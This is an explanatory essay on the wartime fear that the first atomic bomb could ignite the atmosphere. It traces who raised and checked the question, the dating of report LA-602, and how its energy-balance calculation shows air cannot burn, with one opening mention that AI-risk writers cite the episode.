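# The atmospheric ignition calculations before the Trinity test: a wartime safety check and its lessons for AI

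## What did the scientists fear, and why was it a reasonable question?

In 1942 physicists planning the first atomic bomb asked whether its explosion could start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the Earth, an event usually called atmospheric ignition. They calculated that it could not, and the work went on. On 16 July 1945 the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity, and the air did not ignite. Writers on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence now cite the episode as a precedent, some as a model of care and others as a case of scientists risking the planet.

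### The project and the people

The Manhattan Project was the American programme, with British and Canadian help, to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. It grew out of fear of a German bomb. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had discovered in 1938 that uranium nuclei can split, and physicists who had fled Europe worried that their former colleagues would use the discovery to make a weapon. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt by letter in August 1939. The German effort came to little, but the Allies did not learn this until 1944 (Gosling 2010, *The Manhattan Project*). In 1942 the physicists believed they were in a race with Germany and might be behind.

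At that point Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who ran the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, was responsible for the physics of the bomb. He asked J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theorist at Berkeley, to lead the bomb's design work, and Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists there that summer. Oppenheimer later directed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the bomb. Leslie Groves, an army general, took charge of the whole Manhattan Project later in 1942, after the question about the air had first come up.

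Edward Teller, a Hungarian émigré in Oppenheimer's group, was already more interested in a hydrogen bomb than in the bomb the group had met to discuss. Hans Bethe, who had left Nazi Germany and taught at Cornell, had worked out just before the war which nuclear reactions power the sun. Emil Konopinski was younger and had held a fellowship under Bethe. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes Konopinski as Teller's graduate student, but his thesis advisor was George Uhlenbeck at Michigan. Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist whose team started the first nuclear reactor that December in Chicago, was not part of the Berkeley group, but a remark of his prompted much of its discussion.

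### Splitting nuclei and joining them

An atom has a tiny, positively charged nucleus, made of protons and neutrons, with electrons around it. Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus, such as uranium-235. A neutron can trigger it because it has no charge, so the nucleus does not repel it. Each split releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official record of Los Alamos, puts the energy at about 170 million electron-volts (MeV) per nucleus. A chemical reaction typically yields a few electron-volts per molecule. If every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 split, the energy released would equal that of about 17,000 tons of TNT.

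The scientists feared that fusion, in which light nuclei join or rearrange into more stable ones, might spread through the atmosphere. For example, two nuclei of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, can merge into helium and a neutron, releasing about 3 MeV. Nobody feared that fission would spread this way, because only the heaviest nuclei release energy by splitting, and air contains almost none of them.

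Fusion is much harder to start than fission because the two nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other. A slow nucleus almost always bounces off this electrical repulsion, called the Coulomb barrier. Quantum mechanics allows a nucleus that lacks the energy to get over the barrier to "tunnel" through it occasionally, as George Gamow worked out in the 1920s, but the chance falls very steeply as the energy drops, and it also falls as the charges rise. At any given distance, the repulsion is proportional to the product of the two charges, which is 1 for a pair of deuterium nuclei and 49 for a pair of nitrogen nuclei, with seven protons each.

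Physicists express the likelihood of a reaction as a cross section, the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. The unit is the barn, 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, roughly the area of a large nucleus seen face on. A cross section changes with the energy of the collision, so a single value is rarely enough to judge how likely a reaction is.

Temperature is a measure of how fast the particles of a gas are moving. Physicists who study very hot gases often give it as an energy, with 1 MeV corresponding to about 11.6 billion kelvin. At any temperature some nuclei move much faster than the average, and these do most of the fusing. Fusion therefore begins slowly at temperatures far below those at which the typical nucleus could clear the barrier.

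### Why nitrogen, and why also water

Scientists suspected nitrogen partly because it makes up nearly four fifths of the air and partly because its ordinary nucleus, with seven protons and seven neutrons, is rather loosely bound compared with neighbouring nuclei. When two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, their protons and neutrons can regroup into more tightly bound nuclei, and the difference in binding energy is released as energy of motion. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the reaction that Teller and Konopinski later treated as the most energetic produces magnesium and a helium nucleus and releases up to 17.7 MeV. Bethe, looking back, described the products as oxygen and carbon. Either reaction releases more energy than the fusion of two deuterium nuclei.

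Oxygen, most of the remaining fifth of the air, is a poorer candidate. Its nucleus is one of the most tightly bound among the light elements, so there is less to gain from breaking it up, and with eight protons it also meets a stronger repulsion. (Physicists did come back to oxygen in the 1950s, when they were planning hydrogen bombs hundreds of times more powerful and thinking about the sea.)

Hydrogen was the second worry. Dry air has hardly any, but water vapour contains it, and an explosion over the ocean would throw up a lot of steam. A hydrogen nucleus has a single proton, so the repulsion between it and a nitrogen nucleus is only a seventh of that between two nitrogen nuclei at the same distance. According to Compton's later account, which Philip Ball retells in Nautilus, Oppenheimer worried about the hydrogen in the oceans themselves as well as the nitrogen in the air.

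The worry about water came back in public in early 1946, when the US Navy was planning bomb tests at sea, including one below the surface. Bethe (1946) answered it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Two ordinary hydrogen nuclei can fuse only if one proton turns into a neutron and emits a positron during the collision, and this happens so rarely that the hydrogen would last billions of years even at the temperature of the sun's centre. Deuterium fuses far more readily, but only about one in 6,000 hydrogen atoms in sea water is deuterium.

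### When would the air keep burning?

A bomb might heat a ball of air enough to make a few nitrogen nuclei fuse, but that alone would not cause a catastrophe. The fragments would fly off at high speed, collide with other nuclei and help keep the ball hot. Meanwhile, the ball would lose energy, mainly because its electrons give off radiation when nuclei deflect them. This radiation, called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"), escapes because air is transparent to it.

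For the air to ignite, fusion must add energy to the hot region faster than the region loses it. Otherwise the air cools, fusion slows and adds even less energy, and the reaction dies within moments. The region must also be large enough for the fragments to deposit their energy inside it and bring the neighbouring air to the same state. If it is too small, the fragments escape before heating the air much.

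Hawkins and colleagues explain the word "thermonuclear" by comparing the reaction to ordinary burning, and the comparison holds up to a point. A match heats a corner of a sheet of paper until it burns, and the burning corner then heats the paper beside it. A damp sheet goes out because it loses heat faster than the flame supplies it. Both kinds of reaction have an ignition temperature, at which the heat gained just balances the heat lost. Molecules also need a certain energy before they will react, which is the counterpart of the Coulomb barrier between nuclei.

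The differences between ordinary fire and the reaction Teller had in mind matter more, though. Chemical burning rearranges the electrons of atoms and leaves the nuclei alone. It needs both fuel and oxygen, and air can't be the fuel because nitrogen and oxygen absorb energy when they combine. In Teller's reaction, nitrogen would be the only fuel. The reaction would need no oxygen, so nothing could smother it, and there was nitrogen all around the planet.

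Nuclear explosions are also far hotter. A conventional explosive reaches about 5,000°C, according to *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of the US government's handbook on weapons effects, while the residues of a fission bomb reach several tens of millions of degrees. A flame loses much of its heat slowly, by warming the cool air around it, whereas gas hot enough for fusion loses energy as radiation, which travels at the speed of light. A thermonuclear fire can therefore go out even with fuel all around it, contrary to what everyday experience of fire suggests.

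Many scientists wrote to Bethe to ask why stars can sustain nuclear reactions if air and water cannot. Stars can do so because they are so large. Radiation from the centre of the sun takes an enormously long time to escape (millions of years, by Wiescher and Langanke's figure), so even a very slow reaction is enough to keep the centre hot. Radiation escapes far more quickly from a pocket of air or water heated by a bomb. According to Bethe, either the reaction there must release energy faster than radiation carries it away, or the bomb must heat a very large volume all at once, which would take far more explosive than anyone had contemplated.

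### Why the question arose in 1942

The idea of setting the world alight was older than the bomb. In 1903 Ernest Rutherford, who later discovered the atomic nucleus, speculated about a wave of atomic disintegration that might destroy the planet. In 1942 a group of physicists was working seriously on an almost identical problem, whether a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, because they hoped to build a hydrogen bomb.

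The question began at Columbia University in 1941, when Fermi suggested to Teller that a fission explosion might ignite fusion in deuterium. (HistoryNet dates the conversation to early 1942.) *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory* (2012), a history of a Moscow institute whose physicists worked on a similar scheme, describes the arrangement as a long tube of liquid deuterium with an atomic bomb at one end. The bomb sends a shock wave down the tube that compresses and heats the deuterium. The wave continues to the far end if the nuclear reactions release more energy than escapes through the tube's surface, and fades if they release less. The same condition applies to the atmosphere, where the fuel would be nitrogen and there is no tube.

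Teller at first decided that Fermi's idea would not work. While waiting in Chicago for the Berkeley meeting, he and Konopinski set out to write a report proving this, so that nobody else would waste time on the idea, but their calculation indicated that it would work. They took the calculation with them to Berkeley. The theory of the fission bomb seemed to be in good order there, and *The Berkeley summer study* (Seidel, 1992) recounts that the discussion soon drifted to the proposed hydrogen bomb, which came to be called the "superbomb" or the Super. Once the group thought that a fission bomb could ignite a vessel of deuterium, it had good reason to ask what else the bomb might ignite. Bethe recalled Teller asking, "Well, how about the air?" in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

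The group was unusually well equipped to find out. Gamow and Teller had published a method in 1938 for calculating how fast nuclei react in the hot interior of a star, and Bethe had independently done much the same. The method combines the spread of speeds in a hot gas with the cross section at each speed, and it works for a fireball as well as for a star.

Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, and a case from the same project shows how far off an educated guess about fusion could be. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) describes how physicists at Purdue University in 1943, and then at Los Alamos in 1945–46, measured the reaction between deuterium and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. At the energies that matter for a weapon, its cross section was about a hundred times that of deuterium with deuterium. The cause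 was a resonance, a coincidence between the energy of the colliding pair and an excited state of the nucleus they form, which nobody could have predicted. Bethe, who knew as much about such reactions as anyone, for a time did not believe the Purdue results.

A surprise of that size would not by itself make air flammable. Theory limits how much a resonance can speed up a reaction, and Bethe later argued that even the strongest possible resonance would leave the reaction far short of igniting the air at the temperatures a bomb could produce around it. But the possibility of such a surprise was a good reason to do the calculation rather than rely on a physicist's sense of what was plausible.

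The alarm also came partly from a mistake about deuterium. In the summer of 1942 the group thought that liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite, and in its report on the meeting it described a method "that can be guaranteed to work". Deuterium proved very hard to ignite with a fission bomb, and the hydrogen bomb took another ten years and a different design. None of the physicists could have known in July 1942 how hard it would be. Air was a much worse fuel than deuterium. Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that the idea of burning the atmosphere was "absolute nonsense", but in the same interview he gave Teller credit for raising it.

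## Who raised the danger, who checked it, and what was written down?

Bethe gave that verdict almost half a century after the event, and most of what historians know about the wartime check comes from similar recollections. Compton published his in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. Robert Serber, a theorist who helped Oppenheimer run the Berkeley group, wrote his for a book published in 1992. Bethe and Serber agree that Teller raised the question in the summer of 1942 and that Bethe answered it, and all three men say Oppenheimer passed it on to Compton. They disagree about how long the question stayed open and how much it frightened people. Wartime papers could settle this, but very few are known. Writers often cite one report as the safety check before Trinity, but it dates from about thirteen months after the test.

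### Teller's question and Bethe's answer

Hawkins and colleagues date the Berkeley conference to late June 1942 and name nine attendees: Oppenheimer, Bethe, Teller, Konopinski, Serber, John Van Vleck, Felix Bloch, and two of Oppenheimer's young theorists, Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson. Serber's *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992) adds Richard Tolman. Serber remembered that Teller arrived each morning with a bright idea and Bethe refuted it overnight.

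The hydrogen bomb went through this routine too. Bethe objected that Teller's calculation for deuterium had left out radiation. If the hot gas comes into balance with the light around it, the energy held by the light rises with the fourth power of the temperature, so most of any extra heat goes into the light instead of heating the nuclei. Bethe then found that fast electrons also lose energy to light when they collide with it, which the group called the inverse Compton effect, after Arthur Compton's Nobel-winning discovery. Serber wrote that Teller's figures never really recovered.

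By Serber's account, Bethe dealt with the air in the same way. He put in the numbers and showed that it could not ignite. Serber said the question was open "only for a few hours". Bethe told Horgan that he had looked at whether two nitrogen nuclei could get through the Coulomb barrier and react, and had found it "incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller was very quickly convinced.

It is unclear whether Teller had brought any figures of his own. In 1991 Bethe described only a question from Teller. But in a 1982 interview, which Philip Ball quotes in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said he had disbelieved the idea from the first minute and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. None of these accounts gives a number from Bethe's own work or identifies a copy of it.

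The few hours became one hour in a later article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which John Lestone, a scientist there, says Bethe went away and came back to say "rubbish". The article refers readers to *The Los Alamos Primer* for the story. Serber told it in the preface he wrote for the 1992 edition, but the reference makes it sound like part of a wartime document, because the Primer proper is a set of notes from lectures he gave in April 1943. Those notes have 22 headings, and none of them concerns fusion.

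The official history does not place the question at Berkeley either. Hawkins and colleagues list what the conference discussed: the deuterium reaction, shock waves, the damage a bomb might do (judged partly from the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax) and the state of the measurements. The list does not include igniting the air, and their later passage on that subject names neither Teller nor Bethe. This is weak evidence that nobody raised it at Berkeley. Hawkins warned in his preface that an official record has to omit much that is personal, and a scare that one man started and another ended the same day would be easy to leave out. But without a mention in the official history, the Berkeley origin of the question and the parts Teller and Bethe played are known only from people's recollections.

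### Oppenheimer's journey to Compton

Oppenheimer took the idea more seriously than Bethe did. Bethe recalled him getting "quite excited" and going to Compton, then his superior. Most of the drama in later retellings comes from Compton's own account. In that account, Compton was on a short holiday with his wife and son at a lake house in Michigan when Oppenheimer telephoned to say he was coming. Oppenheimer came by train, and Compton drove him to the lake, where they could talk in secret. Oppenheimer then explained his fears about the sea and the air.

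Nautilus dates this meeting to July 1943 and describes Oppenheimer travelling from Los Alamos. That cannot be right, because by then Los Alamos had been open for months and Oppenheimer answered to Groves. Wiescher and Langanke write that he travelled from Berkeley in the summer of 1942, which fits what Bethe remembered.

Serber remembered no journey. He wrote that Oppenheimer made the "big mistake" of mentioning the matter to Compton on the telephone. Serber was in a good position to know, since he and his wife lived that year in a room over Oppenheimer's garage, but he was writing fifty years later. Compton's account includes both a telephone call and a visit, so Serber may have remembered only the call. Compton and Bethe both described Oppenheimer and Compton meeting in person, and that seems the safer reading, although Bethe could have learned of the meeting from Compton's book.

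The order of events matters more than whether Oppenheimer visited Compton or telephoned him. Bethe said that Oppenheimer was convinced only after he returned from seeing Compton. If that is correct, Oppenheimer left Berkeley before he had accepted Bethe's answer, and perhaps before Bethe had one. The train took days, and Serber said the calculation took only hours, so the group in Berkeley had probably stopped worrying by the time Oppenheimer and Compton reached the lake.

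Bethe told Horgan that Compton had not seen his calculations or the better ones Konopinski did later, so the idea of igniting the atmosphere still haunted Compton after the war. This is a little strange because, as Wiescher and Langanke point out, Compton was the leading expert on the scattering of light by electrons. That scattering is one of the main ways very hot air cools, so few senior people in the project were better able to follow the argument.

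It is also unclear what the two men decided. Wiescher and Langanke, drawing on *Atomic Quest*, write that the two men wanted further experiments to confirm that the reaction would not run away. Nobody measured the nitrogen reaction until the 1950s. According to Nautilus, the two men thought they had no choice but to continue with the bomb, because of the Germans, and planned to quantify the risk as they went. The first decision would have made the safety question depend on new data, while the second would have left it to theorists working alongside the designers, which is closer to what happened.

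Ball also finds it odd that Compton wrote as if Oppenheimer had come to tell him about the discovery of fusion. Physicists had known of fusion for years, and Mark Oliphant had demonstrated it in a Cambridge accelerator in the early 1930s. Compton presumably meant the discovery that a fission bomb might be able to set off a fusion bomb. That was momentous news in itself, and Oppenheimer may have crossed the country as much to report a new weapon as to report a danger. If so, Compton's later account understates the weapon's part in the trip, either because he misremembered or because the danger made a better story.

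Compton's story reached a mass audience in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck retold it in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the main passages, including the figure of three chances in a million. Buck's article does not count as independent confirmation, because many of its quotations repeat *Atomic Quest* almost word for word, and Ball doubts how much of the interview took place.

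Serber blamed Compton for keeping the scare alive during the war as well. In his account, Compton talked, the question got into "a document that went to Washington", and every so often somebody there noticed it and sent the question back down. Serber gave no author, title or date for this document. If it is identified, it will be the best wartime evidence of the scare. His account would also explain why, according to *The Berkeley summer study*, the worry did not disappear entirely until Trinity, even though Bethe had shown in 1942 that it was unfounded.

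Officials in Berlin asked a similar question in the same year. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his 1970 memoir that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission chain reaction might continue without limit, and had received no final answer. He recalled that Hitler was not pleased at the thought of ruling over "a glowing star", though he sometimes joked about it. Speer's question was about fission, and he does not mention fusion in air or any calculation. The German project lost its priority because the scientists doubted that they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, not because of Speer's question.

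### Los Alamos, 1943 to 1945

Oppenheimer arrived in New Mexico in the middle of March 1943 to open the new laboratory. At about that time he wrote a list of questions on the back of a letter from his bank. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) reproduces the list. Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, takes it to be an agenda for the laboratory's April conference. The letter is dated 11 March, so Oppenheimer wrote the list no earlier than that.

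Most of the list concerns the fission bomb: critical masses, efficiency, the chances of a "fizzle", the chemistry and metallurgy. But in item H, Oppenheimer asked, "What are the chances of initiating thermonuclear reactions? What would this do?" He was most likely asking about the Super, because the same item asks about the scientific and developmental problems and requests an estimate of the time, which are questions about something one intends to build. "What would this do?" could include effects on the atmosphere, but he did not mention it. The list shows only that he was thinking about fusion in the spring of 1943, not that he feared igniting the atmosphere.

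Hawkins and colleagues address the question much more directly in their account of what the laboratory knew at the time of the April conference. They write that "in the early period of the project" the staff gave the most careful attention to whether a bomb could start a thermonuclear reaction in the light elements of the atmosphere. They also mention the Earth's crust, which none of the later recollections do. The staff found that the reaction between nitrogen nuclei would be the easiest to start, made pessimistic assumptions about it, and concluded that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at any temperature.

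This passage is the best evidence that somebody did a proper calculation well before Trinity. Hawkins worked at Los Alamos, could draw on the laboratory's files and staff, and signed his preface on 6 August 1946, while memories were fresh. But the "early period" could mean 1942, 1943 or both, and Hawkins cites no report in the passage. The laboratory also released the history in 1961 with a note that nobody had verified it for accuracy.

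Bethe told Horgan that at Los Alamos Teller put "a very good calculator", Konopinski, on the problem. Konopinski and someone else, whose name is inaudible on the recording, showed in great detail why the atmosphere could not burn. Bethe rated this work well above his own first attempt and said that they wrote "one or two very good papers".

One paper is certainly LA-602, the Los Alamos report of 1946. The other, if there was one, may be an unpublished paper by Konopinski and Teller that some later writers date to 1943 and cite as LA-001. A 1943 paper would matter because it would be a written safety analysis from two years before the test. But it seems to exist only as a citation, and nobody quotes it. The number is also suspicious, because LA-1 is the number of Serber's Primer, also from spring 1943, and a cataloguer or an author could easily have confused the two.

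The 1943 paper probably existed, but we can't rely on anything it is supposed to contain. Hawkins must have got his account of the early work from somewhere, and Konopinski would not normally have done a long calculation for a secret laboratory without writing it up. Carr, who had access to the laboratory's archives, also writes that Konopinski followed Bethe in showing that ignition could not happen. But the sources he cites around this episode are Bethe's 1991 interview and a memoir by Groves, not a wartime calculation.

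### Fermi's bets and Conant's alarm

On the eve of the test, Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Groves was not amused at first, but he wrote in his 1962 memoir that he had later changed his mind because the talk had eased the tension among the people at the base camp. Bethe told Horgan that Fermi did not believe in the danger and wanted to relieve the strain, and that "maybe a few people took that bet".

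The scientists' other bets that week give a better idea of what they feared. The physicist Norman Ramsey is supposed to have bet that the bomb would yield nothing. On 14 July a trial of the explosive shell, without its plutonium, had seemed to show that the implosion would be too weak to work. Bethe rechecked the data over the next few hours and concluded that the bomb would probably go off. Meanwhile George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives work, tried to cheer Oppenheimer up by betting him a month's salary against ten dollars that the bomb would work. Carr describes all this at some length and gives atmospheric ignition a few sentences, which is probably about the right proportion.

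James Conant was less calm when the bomb exploded. Conant, a chemist, the president of Harvard and one of the government's chief scientific administrators, watched from the base camp with Groves. He expected a quick flash, but a white light filled the sky and seemed to last for seconds. In notes he wrote the next day, he recalled immediately thinking that something had gone wrong and that the reaction in the atmosphere, which people had once discussed and had joked about a few minutes earlier, had actually happened.

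Conant's notes deserve more attention as evidence than they usually get. Fermi's bets are known from a 1962 memoir and a 1991 interview, but Conant wrote during the war. He confirms that someone was joking about the end of the world just before the explosion, and that the project's scientists had earlier discussed it seriously. Of the papers historians usually quote on this episode, his notes are the only ones from before Japan's surrender that explicitly mention the burning of the air.

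Conant's notes are weaker evidence of what he believed. Anyone might panic for a moment on seeing the first nuclear explosion, and the notes do not show that he thought the risk was real before the test. But he already knew of the idea, and it came back to him when he saw the explosion. Either nobody had explained to him why the atmosphere would not ignite, or somebody had and the explanation did not reassure him in that moment.

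### LA-602 comes after the test

Teller is the first participant known to have put the result on paper, and he did so after the war. On 31 October 1945 he wrote to Fermi to answer possible objections to the Super, including that it could ignite the atmosphere. He wrote that careful calculations had shown there was "not the remotest possibility" of this. He added that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions at that time had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts".

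Teller wanted to build the Super, so he had a motive to make Trinity look riskier by comparison. But he had no reason to invent pre-Trinity conclusions in a letter to Fermi, who had been at Los Alamos and would have known they were false. The letter is therefore good evidence that the physicists had reached a view before July 1945, based on less data than they later had. It does not show whether anyone had written up that view.

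In March 1946 an outsider, Percy Bridgman, wrote to Bethe with concerns about the Navy's planned underwater test. Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who studied matter under high pressure, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. But he doubted that anyone could imagine everything that might happen so far beyond past experience, and he thought the case for taking even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He also worried that if the public later learned that physicists had gone ahead on a flimsy argument, it might turn on them and end scientific freedom.

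Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos, sent Bridgman's letter on to Groves. Bethe's reassuring *Bulletin* article came out in the same month. Bridgman's letter may also have prompted the laboratory to set out its full argument about whether the air could ignite. The timing fits, but no other evidence of a link is known.

That full argument is LA-602, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated 14 August 1946, though some catalogues and citations give April 1946 or 23 August 1946. The year is not in doubt, since a document-room stamp on the report also has a date in 1946. All these dates fall after Trinity, Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If either August date is right, LA-602 also came too late for the two bomb tests that the Navy held at Bikini that July.

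The report was written about a year after the Trinity test, but a common version of the story puts it before. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019), for example, says that somebody commissioned a study and that Teller and Konopinski announced their findings under the report's title six months before the test, which is a year and a half too early. The mistake is understandable, because the report deals with the question that the physicists had asked in 1942, and two of its three authors were present then. It also stayed secret until the 1970s (1973 according to Nautilus, 1979 according to Wiescher and Langanke), so for decades few people could check the date.

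Part of LA-602 is probably the wartime calculation, typed up late. But the report also looks ahead to thermonuclear bombs and to fission bombs much larger than any that existed, and it does not say which parts of the argument were old. Hawkins's official history does not settle this. He signed its preface eight days before the date on LA-602, and the pessimistic assumptions he describes are very like the ones in that report. He may have been summarising an early paper that has since disappeared, or he may equally have had a draft of LA-602 and credited its results to the early period.

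Conant's notes, Teller's letter and Hawkins's history all date from within about thirteen months of the test. Together they make it very hard to doubt that the physicists considered atmospheric ignition beforehand and decided that it would not happen. The recollections of Bethe and Serber agree. But there is no good evidence that anyone at Trinity had a finished safety report at the time, and people who cite the episode as a model of written risk assessment are relying on a document from 1946. Readers can check the calculation in that document, but the wartime calculation, with whatever cross sections and margins it used, is not available.

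## How does the calculation show that air will not burn?

LA-602, by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, treats separately two questions that popular accounts tend to combine. The first is whether fusion in a patch of air that is already hot, however it was heated, would add energy faster than radiation carried it away. The second is whether a bomb could heat that much air at all. If fusion adds energy too slowly at every temperature, air has no ignition point, and the bomb's limited power is only a second safeguard.

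Fusion researchers still start from the same comparison. *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024) defines a fuel's ideal ignition temperature as the temperature at which heating by fusion exceeds the energy lost to bremsstrahlung. The temperature is "ideal" because the calculation ignores all other losses and assumes that the charged fragments leave all their energy in the gas. Both simplifications favour ignition, so a fuel that fails this test will also fail in practice.

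### A policy of exaggeration

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had no measurement of the nitrogen reaction, so they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" at any questionable point. They chose the assumption that would make air burn most easily rather than guess the most likely cross section. Their heating rate is therefore an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower.

They applied the policy first to the fragments of each reaction, assuming that none escapes and that every fragment gives up its energy on the spot. They also assumed that all of this energy goes to other nuclei, where it can help cause more reactions, although a fragment loses some of it directly to electrons, which soon radiate it away. *Revisiting p-11B Fusion* (2026), a paper on a proposed reactor fuel of hydrogen and boron, makes the same assumption in its energy balance.

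### How much energy could fusion add?

Two nitrogen nuclei contain 14 protons and 14 neutrons between them, and these can regroup in several ways. The most energetic result is a single silicon nucleus and a gamma ray, with a release of about 27 MeV. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set this one aside, because nuclei merge like that far less often than they throw out a particle, and because the gamma ray would escape without heating the air. Of the other outcomes, the one that makes magnesium and a helium nucleus (an alpha particle) releases the most. Aluminium and a proton come close behind, while oxygen and carbon release only about 10 MeV. Real collisions would produce a mixture, but the three men credited every reaction with the 17.7 MeV they had calculated for magnesium. (Modern nuclear masses give 17.2 MeV.)

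They chose an equally generous cross section of about 2 barns by treating the nuclei as solid balls and counting every contact as a reaction. Many nuclei that touch would actually bounce apart, and later measurements found a smaller cross section.

The heating rate then follows from a short formula:

gain per nitrogen nucleus = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹. σ is the cross section, v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and the brackets mean an average over the speeds in the hot gas. Q is the energy of one reaction, 17.7 MeV. The factor of ½ is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

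At a temperature of 1 MeV, two nitrogen nuclei approach each other at about 6,000 kilometres a second on average. With a target area of 2 barns, a nucleus would last about 20 microseconds before reacting, which gives an energy gain of 0.42 MeV per microsecond for each nucleus. The average speed rises with the square root of the temperature, so the gain at temperature T is 0.42√T MeV per microsecond, with T in MeV.

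This version, with a constant cross section, ignores the Coulomb barrier. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore worked out another version in which the cross section is 2 barns only above the barrier energy of about 8.5 MeV. Below that energy, they multiplied this value by Gamow's tunnelling probability. A pair of nuclei with half the energy needed to clear the barrier gets through only about once in 100,000 attempts.

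The table compares the two versions at three temperatures, with values recalculated from the assumptions in LA-602. The gains are in MeV per microsecond for each nitrogen nucleus.

| Temperature of the nuclei | Collisions with enough energy to clear the barrier | Gain, constant cross section | Gain with tunnelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MeV | 0.2% | 0.42 | 0.002 |
| 3 MeV | 23% | 0.73 | 0.2 |
| 10 MeV | 79% | 1.3 | 1.1 |

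At 1 MeV the barrier cuts the gain by a factor of about 200, but by 10 MeV it makes little difference because most collisions have enough energy to overcome it. All three temperatures are far above the tens of millions of degrees that a fission bomb reaches; 10 MeV is about 116 billion kelvin. At 50 million kelvin, the tunnelling version gives a gain roughly a hundred powers of ten smaller than the constant version does. The barrier alone was therefore enough to rule out ignition by the Trinity bomb, and the rest of LA-602 deals with temperatures that no known bomb could produce.

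Nitrogen might also react with other elements, and the three men closely examined the hydrogen in steam. A proton that strikes ordinary nitrogen can release energy only by sticking to it, and most of that energy leaves as a gamma ray. A proton that strikes nitrogen-15 can produce carbon and an alpha particle, which would heat the air, but only about one nitrogen nucleus in 270 is nitrogen-15. They concluded that hydrogen could add little to what they had already assumed for nitrogen alone.

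They also considered whether the fragments of one reaction might hit fresh nitrogen before slowing down and release more energy. Experimenters had fired neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen and measured a cross section of only about an eighth of a barn, even at the resonance peaks. Nobody had comparable data for protons, but the three men expected them to behave much like neutrons. Since they had already assumed a cross section of 2 barns for every collision between two nitrogen nuclei, these extra reactions made little difference.

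Wiescher and Langanke point out that the 1946 analysis did not cover the reaction in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into carbon-14. Through this reaction, the tests of the following years doubled the share of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere. The omission does not weaken the argument about ignition, because each reaction releases only about 0.6 MeV and uses up a neutron without producing another, so it cannot start a chain reaction.

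### How much energy do the electrons radiate?

Air at these temperatures is a mixture of bare nuclei and free electrons. The electrons give off nearly all the bremsstrahlung, because the nuclei are thousands of times heavier and swerve far less. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller put the loss at 1.7√E MeV per microsecond for the seven electrons per nitrogen nucleus, where E is the energy of each electron in MeV. Averaged over the spread of speeds in the gas, the loss is about 1.9√T, where T is the electron temperature.

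The loss is 0.42√T, which has the same form as the gain with a constant cross section. If electrons and nuclei were equally hot, the air would lose energy more than four times as fast as it gained it, even if nitrogen nuclei did not repel each other. Nitrogen is such a poor fuel partly because of its high nuclear charge, which raises the Coulomb barrier and bends the paths of electrons more sharply. An electron passing a nitrogen nucleus radiates about 49 times as much energy as one passing a hydrogen nucleus at the same speed.

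The electrons would be cooler than the nuclei, though. The reaction heats the nuclei, which heat the electrons by colliding with them. A nitrogen nucleus is about 26,000 times as heavy as an electron, so it passes on very little energy in each collision, just as a bowling ball hardly slows down when it hits a table-tennis ball. The transfer also weakens as the electrons heat up, because a fast electron passes the nucleus too quickly to get much of a push. The electrons settle at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as they gain it from the nuclei.

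When the nuclei are at 10 MeV, the electrons settle at less than half an MeV. Cooler electrons radiate less, so the hot air keeps its energy for longer. If the electrons were as hot as the nuclei, they would radiate at least twenty times as much, and the margin of safety would look enormous. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the electron temperature separately, which gave a much smaller margin.

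An electron at half an MeV moves at a large fraction of the speed of light, so it radiates more than the simple square-root formula predicts. The calculation corrects for this by averaging over the relativistic spread of speeds, which raises the calculated radiation loss by more than half at the top of the energy range.

The correction can also determine whether other fuels ignite. According to *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles*, hydrogen–boron fuel does not ignite at any temperature when the calculation uses the relativistic formula for bremsstrahlung. People have spent decades trying to make this fuel burn. Its nuclei have charges of only one and five, while two nitrogen nuclei, with charges of seven each, repel each other almost ten times as strongly at the same distance.

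### Two curves that never cross

Wiescher and Langanke reprint the graph in which LA-602 brings the gain and the loss together. It has three curves, one for each version of the gain and one for the loss. (Their caption credits the loss curve to Arthur Compton, but the curve shows bremsstrahlung. The effect named after Compton comes in later, as an extra loss.)

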